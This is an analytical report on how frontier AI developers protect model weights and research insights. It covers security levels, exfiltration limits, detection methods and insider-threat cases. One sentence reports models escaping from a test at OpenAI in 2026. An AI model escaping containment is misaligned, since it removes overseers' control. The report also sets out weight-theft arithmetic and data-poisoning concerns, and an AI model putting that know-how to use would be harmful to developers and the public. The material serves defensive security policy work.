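OpenAI describes its defences without saying which attackers they are meant to stop. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to satisfy California's law and the EU's Code, lists controls such as encryption, monitoring, approval by several people and staff screening. The framework says that the security programme follows ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, and that auditors issue SOC 2 Type II reports on whether the controls worked over a period of time. These checks are useful for showing that a company runs its security in an orderly way, but they don't establish that it could keep out a crime syndicate, let alone a state. The EU's Code requires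 OpenAI to describe its Security Goal to the AI Office, so regulators may know more than the public does.

OpenAI's choice of document also illustrates the incentive to be vague. The company names its Governance Framework as the one that counts under California's law, and keeps a separate Preparedness Framework for its own approach, including practices that go beyond legal requirements. That puts the more ambitious promises outside the framework that it has a legal duty to follow. California forbids materially false statements about managing catastrophic risk wherever a developer makes them, including in the Preparedness Framework, but a promise that a company later drops isn't necessarily a false statement.

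Meta's and xAI's commitments look weaker still. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven outside experts graded nine companies, credits Meta with a more detailed framework than before but urges it to adopt measurable thresholds and a way to audit compliance. The index found that xAI had no procedure linking breaches of its danger thresholds to its release decisions, which makes those thresholds "effectively non-binding". The experts graded the companies' safety frameworks as a whole, not just security, and gave Anthropic a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D.

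The index also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if they approach certain danger limits. This matters for security even where the list of controls hasn't changed, because a promise to reach a given level of protection before training a dangerous model offers little assurance if the company can train the model anyway.

### How secure the companies are now

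Outsiders have little to go on when they try to judge how well a company's defences match its promises.

Nevo gives the most definite estimate. He writes that no existing facility or security plan can defend frontier AI systems against a top-priority operation by a highly capable state while still making full use of them, and that the United States would be years away from providing such protection if its security depended on it tomorrow. Nevo led the RAND study and knows the subject as well as anyone outside the companies. But he infers this from existing facilities and companies' published commitments, and his essay reports no test of any particular company's defences.

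Ideally, the chips that run a model would keep its weights encrypted and unreadable even if an attacker controlled the rest of the computer. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) found that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still depend on a separate processor for part of this protection, and that chip makers generally don't design such features to resist physical attack. A company that relies on these chips can't easily reach SL5, however careful it is.

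It is fairly clear that no frontier developer is at SL5, the top of the scale. The middle of the scale is much less certain, because the public cannot currently find out whether a given company could reliably stop a crime syndicate or a determined employee. Google DeepMind's move to 2+ shows what the company considers achievable, and OpenAI's certificates show that someone has checked its procedures, but neither shows whether the company could stop such attackers.

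### The SL5 standard

The SL5 standard is the most demanding proposal so far. Members of the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025, wrote it. They thank OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, among others, but state that this doesn't imply endorsement. The task force's technical group of about 100 people includes security engineers from frontier companies, government specialists and data-centre operators. Version 0.1, from March 2026, is a preliminary draft.

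The SL5 requirements form an "overlay" on NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls. Many entries in the catalogue have blanks for each organisation to fill in. For example, one entry requires vestibules with interlocking doors, which stop an intruder from following someone inside, at "organization-defined locations". The overlay specifies every entrance to and exit from the areas where protected models may be stored or processed. An organisation that already uses the catalogue can see exactly what SL5 would add.

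The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare. Most ordinary controls are missing, and later versions are supposed to add them. The Task Force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to switch it on within six months of deciding to do so. They can change passwords and software settings in six months, but not much else that matters here:

- Buildings need continuous shielded walls and filtered power lines so that nobody outside can pick up signals from the machines, which is much easier to arrange during construction than afterwards.
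- Chip makers fix security features early in a design, so a buyer who wants them has to ask years before the chips arrive.
- Staff with the most sensitive access need deep background checks and continuing supervision, and a company has to build an organisation that can do this lawfully.

The date reflects an expectation that a company's models will be able to do most of its AI research. The company would gain more from using such models internally to build better ones than from selling them to customers, and a rival state would have strong reasons to steal or sabotage them. OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028.

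The draft acknowledges that it is uncertain whether a private company can vet people well enough without government help, and whether anyone can reliably detect training data that an attacker has secretly altered to corrupt a model. It also expresses doubt that long-distance connections between data centres can be made safe from states. If they can't, companies may have to carry large transfers between sites on encrypted physical media, which could make it infeasible to train one model across several sites.

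A legislature couldn't simply copy this draft into law, because a company would then decide both when the highest level of security applies and whether it has met that level. The draft protects "covered models", but each company decides which of its models are covered. The company's own chief security officer can also certify that its rooms comply with the draft's room standards, which are taken from the government's rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence. These are reasonable choices for a voluntary standard that needs companies' cooperation.

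### A national sprint

Nevo doubts that companies will reach SL5 on their own and proposes a two-to-three-year government programme. The White House would coordinate work on software, hardware, staff, facilities and shared security operations. Defence researchers would find ways to rewrite insecure software, and the government would release some of its anti-tampering technology to chip makers. The Defense or Energy Department would begin with small secure data centres that could run models but not train them, then build full-scale ones for tens of billions of dollars.

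The small centres could also take in a model that turned out to need far more protection than its developer had planned for. The six months in the Task Force's timetable is a long time to wait for adequate security if a company discovers in testing that its new model is dangerous. Using one of the centres as an emergency facility could shorten the wait, though it wouldn't help if someone had already copied the model during training.

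Both proposals aim for "optionality", the ability to reach SL5 quickly while deciding later whether to use it. Nevo argues that developing the tools doesn't in itself slow AI progress, because nobody has to deploy them yet. That is a considerable advantage over an immediate mandate. But the tools are useful only if companies deploy them in time, and a company in a close race will be tempted to wait for clearer evidence of danger. So a government that paid for the sprint would also need to settle in advance who decides whether to deploy them, and on what grounds.

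### Is a modest bar enough?

One argument for a modest security requirement is that security professionals already know how to meet it. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025), a guide to good practice, recommends that developers, as a baseline, protect unreleased weights with NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework, a rough equivalent, or the government catalogue's controls for "high-impact" systems. Auditors know these documents, and a small company can hire people who have worked with them. A regulator could enforce such a requirement soon, without waiting for new chips or buildings.

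The term "established practice" is broad. The Cybersecurity Framework describes outcomes and lets each organisation decide how to achieve them, while the high-impact set lists specific controls. A company like OpenAI, which already follows ISO 27001, might satisfy a loose version of the requirement without changing anything. If lawmakers want a modest requirement to change what companies do, they would do better to name the high-impact controls.

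The other argument for a modest requirement is that strict security slows research. AI researchers run experiments, often many times a day. The SL5 draft would ban interactive programming on the machines that hold the most sensitive weights and require testing and a cryptographic signature for every piece of code that runs there. It would allow rapid experiments elsewhere on the protected network, but some research needs direct access to the weights and would become slower. If only one country imposed these rules, its companies might lose ground to the states the rules were meant to guard against.

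The main argument for a higher standard than established practice is that established practice wasn't designed to stop the attackers who would do the most harm. In Nevo's example, a foreign state plants a hidden flaw in a model and saves it for use in a war, without reducing the company's profits in peacetime. If states are likely to want a model in 2028, a law that requires protection against them only from 2028 will come too late, because the necessary buildings and chips take years to produce.

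Speed and secrecy also conflict less than they seem to if the strictest rules apply to only a few models. A developer doesn't need SL5 for a year-old chatbot, for example. The best arrangement is probably a minimum level of security for every frontier developer, with specific controls to protect against crime syndicates and insiders, and a higher level for models whose theft could do exceptional damage. The minimum would need regular review as AI makes attackers more capable.

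### Can a law demand what nobody can do yet?

Legislators sometimes set targets that no company can currently meet. In 1970, for example, the US Congress ordered carmakers to cut several pollutants by about 90 percent within five or six years. Officials postponed the deadlines, but by 1975 most new American cars had catalytic converters. The strict target and its deadline gave manufacturers a reason to build something they had said was impractical.

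The comparison is encouraging up to a point, because inspectors can measure exhaust emissions but can't routinely run tests on the scale of the operations that SL5 is meant to stop. The closest substitute is Nevo's proposal that the National Security Agency, Cyber Command and the CIA attack important AI systems every three months, using unknown software flaws, physical entry and deception. A successful attack would show the company that its security had failed, and an unsuccessful one would give it some evidence of success, though not proof. Without such a test, a law requiring SL5 would in practice only require companies to say that they had reached it.

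A law requiring companies to withstand attacks by the most capable states from next year would therefore be a bad one. Every company would break it immediately, and the regulator would have to ignore the breaches or choose whom to punish. Requiring steps toward that level of security is more promising, and the SL5 draft shows how to do it. Nobody can reliably detect corrupted training data, so the draft instead requires companies to hold outside data in a separate area, screen it as well as they can, and invest in better methods. An inspector can check all of that today. A law could likewise require a company to order suitable chips, plan a secure building and start vetting staff by fixed dates.

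Lawmakers could also prohibit companies from training or running a model with certain dangerous capabilities until they can guard it against specified attackers. This wouldn't demand the impossible, since a company can always comply by waiting. The early company policies worked this way. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who helped develop the idea with METR, explains that such policies were meant as "forcing functions" that would push a company to try very hard to have a safeguard ready once it had publicly tied that safeguard to a capability. Companies have since retreated from promises to pause, which suggests that the prospect of embarrassment alone didn't push them hard enough.

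The EU's Code contains a version of this rule. Signatories may proceed with a model only if they find its risks acceptable, including the risk of theft, but each signatory writes its own test of what is acceptable. A legislature that wanted more certainty could write the test itself, though it would have to be confident about where it set the capability threshold. If Nevo is right that protection against states is years away, a company whose model crossed the threshold would have to stop work on it for years, or until the government offered a more secure facility.

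## Controls against theft of the weights

A company has to use permissions, locked doors and software to achieve whatever level of security a law requires. A model's weights start on a training cluster, where researchers test and modify them, and the company then copies them to the servers that handle customers' requests. Thieves have different opportunities at each stage, so the controls differ. The appendix to RAND's 2024 study describes these controls in detail and lists what a company would need at each security level.

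### Copies

Training a frontier model takes weeks or months, and machines fail along the way, so companies save the weights at intervals, as checkpoints, to resume from after a crash. A three-month run that saves a checkpoint every six hours produces about 360, and the late ones may be nearly as capable as the finished model. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, which compares existing standards with the needs of AI, points out that a checkpoint is also a portable copy of the model, and that current standards don't sufficiently cover who can access it.

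A company has to know where its copies of the weights are before it can guard them. At SL2, RAND expects it to keep weights only on servers, never on laptops, and to either block unapproved copies or regularly search its network for them. At SL3, the company keeps the weights in a few centrally managed places. Nobody can make a full copy, even to set up a new data centre, without approval from several people, including a senior executive. These rules stop an opportunist who breaks into a neglected part of the network hoping to find something valuable.

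The rules fail if the inventory misses even one copy of the weights. Extra effort against one type of attack doesn't make up for a gap elsewhere, so a thief who finds a forgotten checkpoint on a test server can bypass the defences around the official copies.

### People

Some of the experts RAND consulted insisted on cutting the number of employees with access to the weights to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or infeasible. RAND's SL3 list allows 100 people to run their own code on the weights under an output limit, 50 to work with them directly on an isolated network, and 20 to make copies.

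Joint approval makes these permissions harder to abuse. In one version, described in a 2025 report by Anthropic, an employee who needs the weights has to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. Neither a criminal with one employee's stolen login nor a dishonest employee can get in alone, but a dishonest employee can still get in if a colleague colludes or approves requests without reading them.

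Among insiders, Anthropic's security standard covered only those it called "basic", meaning staff without access to the systems that process the weights. It explicitly excluded state programmes that target the company specifically and "sophisticated" insiders, meaning staff who had such access or could request it. Joint approval may well stop some of these insiders, but the company didn't commit to stopping them.

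### Software between people and the weights

Researchers have to use the weights but rarely need to read them, so at SL3 RAND wants even authorised staff to reach them only through software that makes copying difficult. A company could offer a few approved functions, such as sending text to the model and getting text back. It could also let researchers run any code in a closed environment that releases only a little data, perhaps 1 gigabyte a month per person. For the most flexible work, it could let them use the weights freely on computers without outside connections, in a room where storage devices are banned.

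These restrictions stop an insider, or an outsider who has taken over an insider's account, from copying the file with one command. Approved functions can still leak the weights through a series of requests that each look harmless. For example, if a function returns a single weight, someone who calls it enough times can copy the whole model. *Security Architecture*, a part of the SL5 standard, calls thefts that combine permitted operations "composition attacks" and notes that the protections built into current AI chips don't prevent them.

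### Encryption while the model runs

Ordinary encryption protects the weights on a stolen disk or in an intercepted transfer. But a chip has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and an attacker who controls the computer at that moment can read them. Confidential computing addresses this by decrypting the weights only inside a sealed area of the chip, which holds the key and runs only code that the company has checked and signed. That code can output only the model's answers. This would stop both an intruder elsewhere on the machine and a dishonest employee of the cloud provider from reading the weights.

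RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step, although it wasn't ready for production use in mid-2024. RAND includes it at Security Level 4 (SL4). It can fail if the signed code contains a flaw or an attacker gains physical access to the chip.

### Limits on outgoing data

A limit on outgoing data is useful even when an intruder can already read the weights, because the intruder still has to send a very large file out over the network.

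A model with one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. The time needed to steal it is

time = size of the copy ÷ rate at which data can leave

Transferring a 2-terabyte copy of the weights out of a developer's network takes about 2.3 days at 10 megabytes a second and about 231 days at 100 kilobytes a second.

Slowing a theft helps mainly by giving the defender more chances to notice it, though it may also leave the thief with an outdated model. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) assume a fixed chance of detection each day, *p*, so a theft lasting *T* days succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*. If *p* is 2 percent, a theft that takes 2.3 days succeeds about 95 percent of the time, and one that takes 231 days succeeds about 1 percent of the time.

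A thief doesn't have to take all 2 terabytes. RAND advises companies to assume that a thief will keep only 4 bits of each weight, which cuts the file to a quarter of its size and still leaves a decent model. It adds that in a mixture-of-experts model, a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. Brown and colleagues found that a thief willing to restore the model's performance afterwards could compress it 16 to 100 times with little loss. They tested 16-fold compression on a small model of 1.5 billion parameters, and the higher figures depend largely on signs that bigger models compress better, so it's uncertain how far a frontier model would shrink.

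| What the thief takes | Size | Time at 10 MB a second | Time at 100 KB a second | Chance of finishing undetected at 100 KB a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full copy | 2 TB | 2.3 days | 231 days | 1% |
| Copy at 4 bits per weight | 500 GB | 14 hours | 58 days | 31% |
| A quarter of the 4-bit copy, or a full copy compressed 16 times | 125 GB | 3.5 hours | 14.5 days | 75% |
| Full copy compressed 100 times | 20 GB | 33 minutes | 2.3 days | 95% |

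The last column again assumes a 2 percent daily chance of detection, which is only an illustration. But a limit that looks safe against a full copy can clearly be weak against a compressed one. Under RAND's quota of 1 gigabyte a month, a researcher would need 167 years to steal the full 2 terabytes but only 20 months to steal a 20-gigabyte copy. RAND advised companies to treat the weights as at least ten times smaller than they are, and preferably smaller still, and the compression results suggest that ten times isn't enough.

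The limit also has to apply to the company's total output. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who compromises 10,000 servers and sends a ten-thousandth of the weights from each. If every server sent 100 kilobytes a second, the attacker would have all 2 terabytes in 33 minutes, probably before anyone could respond.

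At SL4, RAND would therefore limit how much data can leave a protected installation, using hardware such as low-capacity cables. It suggests a yearly limit of 5 percent of the size of the weights, though it says the right number needs more research. For a 2-terabyte model, that is 100 gigabytes a year, or about 3 kilobytes a second. At roughly 4 bytes of text per token, the installation could send out about 800 tokens a second, enough to serve 16 customers at 50 tokens a second each.

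This arithmetic helps explain why RAND's experts had a "heated debate" about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and easy to combine with legitimate use, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. Both groups may be right about different machines, because a storage or research server can work under a low cap, but a customer-facing server's purpose is to send data out.

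A company can check the content of what leaves its customer-facing servers as well as the amount. A thief who controls such a server could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary answers. Rinberg and colleagues, one of whom works at Anthropic, propose that a separate trusted machine rerun the model with the same inputs and the same random choices. Unaltered answers should match the rerun except for small hardware differences, so answers with hidden data stand out. In tests on a model with 30 billion parameters, this slowed the thief more than 200-fold. They estimate that stealing a 1-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

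Checking a model's responses for leaked weights can't stop every leak. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) describes a method that lets the defender check after every response while keeping the overall chance of a false alarm below a set level. Some attacks that leaked only a few hundredths of a bit per token went undetected for 250 responses. At three hundredths of a bit per token, a thief would need to collect about 5 trillion tokens of answers to get even a 20-gigabyte copy. Stealing a model at that rate would be very slow, but the same rate could be enough to steal a password or an encryption key.

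Anthropic introduced its first limits on the rate of outgoing data in 2025. Its *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes them as "preliminary" and doesn't give the rates. The company expects to lower the limits over time until a thief would find it very difficult to finish copying the weights before being caught. It also reports that setting the limits forced it to learn what data was leaving its systems, which improved its ability to detect intruders.

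### Buildings and attack exercises

Physical controls guard against theft that a network limit can't prevent, such as someone carrying out a hard drive. At SL3, RAND expects at least two locked doors or staffed checkpoints between any public space and the machines, with frequent sweeps for intruders and monthly sweeps for hidden devices. At SL4, it also expects the company to ban phones and laptops near the weights and to remove or seal unused ports. These measures stop burglars and make it much harder for an employee to carry out a copy. They can fail if equipment arrives with a hidden device inside, or if the attacker is a state that can seize the building.

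Companies can look for gaps by attacking their own systems. For SL3, RAND recommends hiring an elite, well-funded outside team and giving it the system's design, its code and an employee's login. For SL4, RAND also recommends placing software next to the weights that keeps trying to contact the internet, and having a team start inside the protected server and look for ways to get data out. These exercises can show whether the defences would stop criminals of similar skill. They are much weaker evidence that the defences would stop a state with a stock of software flaws that nobody else knows about, and they can create false confidence if the company keeps the team away from its weakest systems.

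No single control is reliable enough to depend on alone. RAND recommends two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, each strong enough to protect the weights if every other layer has failed. If each layer had a 10 percent chance of failing, two independent layers would both fail 1 percent of the time and four would all fail 0.01 percent. These figures don't hold if one stolen administrator account can switch off several layers, because the layers are then not independent.

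A forensic watermark is a hidden pattern in the weights that may help the owner recognise a stolen copy. Brown and colleagues tested several defences and found this one the most promising because it was cheap and reasonably hard to remove. It can help investigators trace a theft but does not prevent one.

### What the Forum, RAND and IAPS recommend

The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* sets out what the Forum, an association of the big developers, regards as basic practice. It draws on material from member companies and discussions with their security experts. Rosen and Covino wrote *After Mythos*, a memo to the White House, for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, in May 2026. Anthropic had by then decided that the hacking abilities of its Mythos Preview model made it too dangerous to release publicly.

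| Control on the weights | Frontier Model Forum | RAND (2024) | IAPS | In all three? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory of copies, storage in few places | No | Yes | No | No |
| Restricted access with joint approval | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Hardened software between staff and weights | No | Yes | No | No |
| Encryption in storage and transit | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Encryption while in use | No | Yes, at SL4 | Yes, as a research priority | No |
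| Limits on outgoing data | No | Yes | No | No |
| Physical protection | Yes, but only in passing | Yes | Yes, through data-centre standards and tamper-resistant hardware | **Yes** |
| Detection of intruders | Yes | Yes | Yes, with the National Security Agency's help | **Yes** |
| Attack exercises | Yes | Yes | Only for federal networks | No |

The omissions from IAPS's memo don't imply disagreement, because the memo advises government and so concentrates on things that companies would struggle to do alone. It recommends that federal agencies speed up technical standards for high-security AI data centres and fund research on confidential computing, and that the National Security Agency offer developers voluntary help with detecting threats.

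The Forum's omissions are more surprising because it is advising developers. Its brief leaves out encryption in use and limits on outgoing data, two of the controls best suited to protecting a very large secret file. A company could follow all of the brief's current advice and still have nothing to slow an intruder who had reached the weights. The Forum presents the brief as a starting point and promises later publications on practices specific to frontier models.

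RAND's later work has moved from listing controls towards getting companies to adopt them. The agenda of a NIST (2026) workshop on data-centre security in July included a talk by RAND's Jair Aguirre on an SL3 standard, alongside one on the SL5 standard. A separate RAND study gives policymakers four options for making developers meet security standards:

- The government enforces standards for developers of high-risk models.
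- The government authorises developers whose products federal agencies may use.
- An industry consortium certifies companies that comply.
- Companies regulate themselves, while the government helps with standards, intelligence and technical expertise.

### What the controls cost

Staffing is the easiest cost to estimate. For SL3, RAND recommends a security team of at least two dozen people or 5 percent of the company's headcount, whichever is larger. Anthropic reported in 2025 that 5.2 percent of its employees worked in security or related roles. At a company with 3,000 employees, 5 percent would be 150 people. At $400,000 each, they would cost $60 million a year, which is small compared with what frontier developers spend on computing.

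The disruption to research is harder to measure and probably matters more to the companies. RAND acknowledges that many current working practices would break its SL3 rules because they give researchers full access to the weights. Its examples include popular software for debugging and for interpretability research, which studies how a model works internally. Some of this research aims to make models safer, so a badly designed control could slow safety work too. At SL4, a change to the software that handles the weights would have to wait at least 24 hours so that several people could review it. Popular machine-learning platforms would probably fail the required security review because they depend on so much outside code.

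Less demanding controls seem to disrupt work much less. Anthropic says it tightened its review of code changes without significantly slowing its engineers, partly by using its model Claude to help with routine reviews. The claim is plausible because the control adds a second check to work that people were already reviewing, though Anthropic has an obvious reason to describe its own measures favorably.

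Companies also lose flexibility in how they use their computing clusters. At SL3, the machines that store the weights can't also run less secure applications. At SL4, the company's equipment needs at least a separate room, which rules out most standard cloud services. The company can't easily lend idle machines to another project or rent extra capacity at short notice.

The Foundation for American Innovation warns that monitoring methods from ordinary office networks may not handle the volume of data in an AI cluster, and that the cost of lost computing time complicates decisions about how to respond to alarms. If a cluster has 100,000 chips and each chip's time is worth $2 an hour, shutting it down for a day to investigate costs $4.8 million, so managers will be reluctant to do that for a type of alarm that is usually false.

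OpenAI's experience in 2026 shows how large the delays can be, although the cause was models escaping from a test rather than theft. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that the company paused some of its work, slowed its testing and put its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold. In August the company also paused internal activities involving its upcoming Astra model until it could meet stricter security requirements. Installing controls before they are urgently needed would probably disrupt research less than such a halt.

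Estimates of what the strictest controls would cost are still largely guesswork. Rosen and Covino propose that federal agencies and industry run models in a small pilot at a secure facility, to test whether advanced protections are practical and measure what they cost. This is a sensible place to start because limits on outgoing data are hardest to accept when a developer runs models for customers.

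### Law or technical standards?

The disagreement over these controls is partly about whether lawmakers should write them into statutes or leave them to technical standards that experts can revise. The case for a statute is that companies can abandon a voluntary practice when it becomes inconvenient. The Forum says its recommendations may not apply to every firm in every situation, so a company can decide that limits on access don't suit it.

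The case for standards is that the details change quickly. RAND expects its advice on AI-specific defences to change rapidly. A 2024 law containing RAND's example quotas might already need amending because of the research on compression. Conventional security advice becomes outdated too. RAND's SL2 list includes changing passwords every several months, but US government guidelines have advised against routine password changes since 2017.

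US federal policy has so far favoured voluntary cooperation. Rosen and O'Brien, in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, welcome the 2026 order as progress on several recommendations in the IAPS memo. The key provisions they list cover access to security tools, sharing information about software flaws, secret tests of models' hacking abilities and a voluntary scheme for early government access. None of these provisions covers how developers should guard their weights.

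Whether a control is better set by law or by a standard depends on how settled it is. RAND's experts largely agreed about what SL1 and SL2 require, differed over details at SL3, and disagreed much more deeply about SL4 and SL5. Lawmakers can safely require a complete inventory of copies, joint approval for making new ones, encrypted storage and regular attack exercises, because new research is unlikely to make any of these a bad idea. A law could also require a limit on outgoing data and make the company show that the limit would hold up against a compressed copy, while leaving the number to a standard that experts review every year. Lawmakers would also have to fund work on the standards, because a law that simply referred to existing ones would share their gaps, including the weak protection of checkpoints.

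## Staff, suppliers and copying through model outputs

A frontier developer could lose much of its lead even if nobody stole its weights. An employee could explain a training method to a rival, a flaw in a supplier's software could let an intruder read internal messages, or a customer could train a competing model on the answers it buys. Limits on outgoing data barely help against any of this. Even under RAND's cap of about 3 kilobytes a second, a one-page description of a new training method would take only about a second to send.

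### Knowledge in code, documents and conversation

Algorithmic insights range from a new way of cleaning training data to a technique that lets a finished model answer faster. To work out how companies could protect such insights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues held a workshop in May 2025 with 20 experts in AI research, safety, and hardware and software security.

Four properties largely determine how hard an insight is to guard:

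- its size, since one person can memorise a few lines of pseudocode but not a training system of tens of thousands of lines
- how many people need it to do their jobs
- where it exists, for instance in code, slides or someone's memory
- whether outsiders can work it out from the product

Model weights are easier to guard than training recipes in nearly every way. A company can ban weights from laptops, but a similar ban would not protect a recipe, because a thief could get it from any one of the code, the planning document or the memory of someone who worked on it. Workshop participants said that even an idea as valuable as the attention mechanism in the transformer, the design behind most language models, could leak through an overheard phone call.

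The study lists 44 ways to steal insights. Six are not on the list for weights, including secretly recording inside a building, reading a screen over someone's shoulder, and drawing an employee into saying too much. The experts worried most about human sources, which include both spies and loyal employees who talk too freely at a conference. They judged that even amateurs could use several routes, such as exposed passwords, former employees and misconfigured systems. In March 2026, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a configuration error made information about Anthropic's Mythos Preview model public earlier than the company intended.

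A company's own AI tools can also leak confidential information. A coding assistant that can read the whole codebase may answer an employee's question with material from a project the employee isn't allowed to see.

### What each level requires

The study defines five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, against the same five classes of attacker that RAND used for weights. Each level includes everything below it and assumes suitable protection for the weights. The table gives some of the measures each level adds.

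| Level | Who may know what | Staff | Suppliers and outside code |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Internal test models stay private | Nothing beyond the measures for weights | Nothing beyond the measures for weights |
| ISL2 | Teams share sensitive research only with people who need it | Security training, exit procedures for leavers, protected reporting of concerns | Only approved browser extensions |
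| ISL3 | Formal compartments with their own access lists and confidentiality agreements; sensitivity labels on documents | Screening of new hires, spot checks, monitoring for unusual behaviour, no personal devices for research | Audits of outside code, fixed software versions |
| ISL4 | Encryption between compartments; two people needed for the most sensitive insights | Strict rules on foreign travel, reporting of relationships, mandatory holidays, review of publications | No AI coding assistants that run on outside servers; independent checks on the hardware supply chain |
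| ISL5 | Nobody works in more than one top compartment | Security clearance or an equivalent, no remote work, living quarters on site | Separate suppliers for separate compartments |

Compartments are the main safeguard from ISL3 upwards. If a company divides its methods into compartments and limits each employee to one, a bribed employee can sell only the methods in that compartment. This can also slow research, because researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different teams. For this reason, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the ISL5 rule against working in two compartments particularly challenging for AI research.

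The experts agreed on ISL1 and ISL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing and shielded rooms were worth the money, while most of those from intelligence work thought them essential against states. In the argument over productivity, both sides generally accepted that strict security would be expensive and that the threat was real. They disagreed about whether a given company's secrets justified the expense.

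The study was written for companies and doesn't recommend a level. According to the study, a developer might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2. For a legal duty, ISL3 looks like a sensible upper limit for now. It is the first level designed to stop dishonest employees, and in the study's view frontier developers can probably start on it today. It would also leave them recognisable as ordinary companies, whereas ISL4 extends into employees' private lives.

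### Insider-threat programmes and background checks

An insider-threat programme relies on software that learns which files each employee normally opens and copies, and at what hours, and flags unusual activity for a person to investigate. Other controls block easy ways to take data out, such as USB drives and screenshots. The programme also covers employees who resign, since they have a reason to take work with them and may still have a login that the company forgot to disable.

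Most of the people such software flags will be innocent, even if the software is good. Suppose that 3 of a company's 3,000 employees are leaking secrets, and that the software flags 90 percent of leakers and 1 percent of everyone else. It will flag about 33 people, and 30 of them will have done nothing wrong. An alert is therefore enough reason to look at some logs, but not to suspend anyone. A law that requires monitoring ought to say what a company may do with the results.

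Background checks have a different weakness, because they cover only a person's past. In 2024 the Justice Department announced the indictment of a Google engineer, whom it accused of moving trade secrets to a personal account while secretly affiliating with Chinese AI companies. Screening at hiring can't reveal an affiliation that begins later, or predict bribery or blackmail. Repeated checks help somewhat, and governments can search records that companies can't. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues concede that planted agents remain difficult to detect, and they rely mainly on dividing access into compartments to limit what any one agent could take.

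### The arrest at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. Prosecutors accuse an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national who joined in July 2025, of planting it about two days earlier. According to the Justice Department, the room regularly hosted talks on proprietary research, product plans and dealings with governments (Kanchwala, 2026, *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device*). Recordings of those talks could reveal a good deal without anyone accessing protected files.

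ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) describes the criminal complaint, which alleges that cameras recorded the engineer near the room about half a dozen times in September, although the engineer had no authority to use it. The complaint also alleges that the engineer had asked a workplace software tool about meeting rooms and calendars. The room had no camera until OpenAI installed one after finding the recorder. The FBI says the new camera filmed the engineer entering and checking behind the television. FBI agents arrested the engineer on 9 October, and OpenAI fired the engineer. The company said it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data.

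The engineer has pleaded not guilty to one count of secretly recording private conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the trial will start on 20 January 2027 and that the charges don't include espionage. On 24 November a judge granted release on $1 million bail. The judge cited insufficient evidence of spying for the Saudi government, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. 凤凰网's *OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获准100万美元保释，将戴电子脚镣居家候审* (2026), a Chinese summary of CNBC's reporting, adds that, according to the defence, prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence for their theory of trade-secret theft. Prosecutors replied that the defence had no basis for assuming the investigation was over.

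*Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier companies at roughly SL3, which should stop insiders. Whoever planted the recorder, that estimate fits badly with an executive meeting room that had no camera and that an employee without permission could apparently enter. However, OpenAI found the device within about two days, while the monthly sweeps for hidden devices that RAND recommends at SL3 would have taken two weeks on average to find it.

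### Privacy, foreign-born staff and open research

Monitoring at work is already common, and an employee who handles secrets worth billions can expect some of it. The harder cases come at ISL4, where the employer wants to know about relationships, travel and social media posts. The records it collects would also be valuable to a foreign intelligence service, since they show which employees have debts, affairs or relatives abroad. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends surveying staff about which restrictions they could work under and offering support such as counselling, and warns that proposals which ignore the burden on the people affected will lead to inertia. That seems right, because researchers who dislike the rules can move to a less careful competitor and take what they know with them.

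AI companies employ many people born abroad, and rules on travel and foreign contacts would affect them most. A researcher who visits parents in Shanghai or Riyadh every year would repeatedly set off alerts. US law generally forbids employers to discriminate by national origin, with some exceptions for jobs that need a security clearance. Treating nationality as a warning sign will also waste investigators' time, because most people with foreign relatives aren't spies, as in the arithmetic above, and the company will overlook citizens who might spy because they need money.

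The alleged evidence against the OpenAI engineer supports a focus on conduct. The engineer was reportedly identified through visits to a forbidden room, questions about calendars, and camera footage, which would have been just as suspicious for anyone else. Nationality mattered later, when prosecutors cited ties to Saudi Arabia to argue that the engineer might flee. An insider-threat duty could require companies to base alerts on access and behaviour, not origin.

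The objection from open research is about what companies should keep secret at all. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the transformer and reinforcement learning from human feedback (training a model on people's ratings of its answers) as examples of insights that would have been very valuable to a thief. Their developers published both, and universities, start-ups and safety researchers have built on them ever since. A strict duty of secrecy in 2017 would have prevented that. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take no position on which insights companies should share, and they point out that some give an advantage for only a few weeks before someone else has the same idea.

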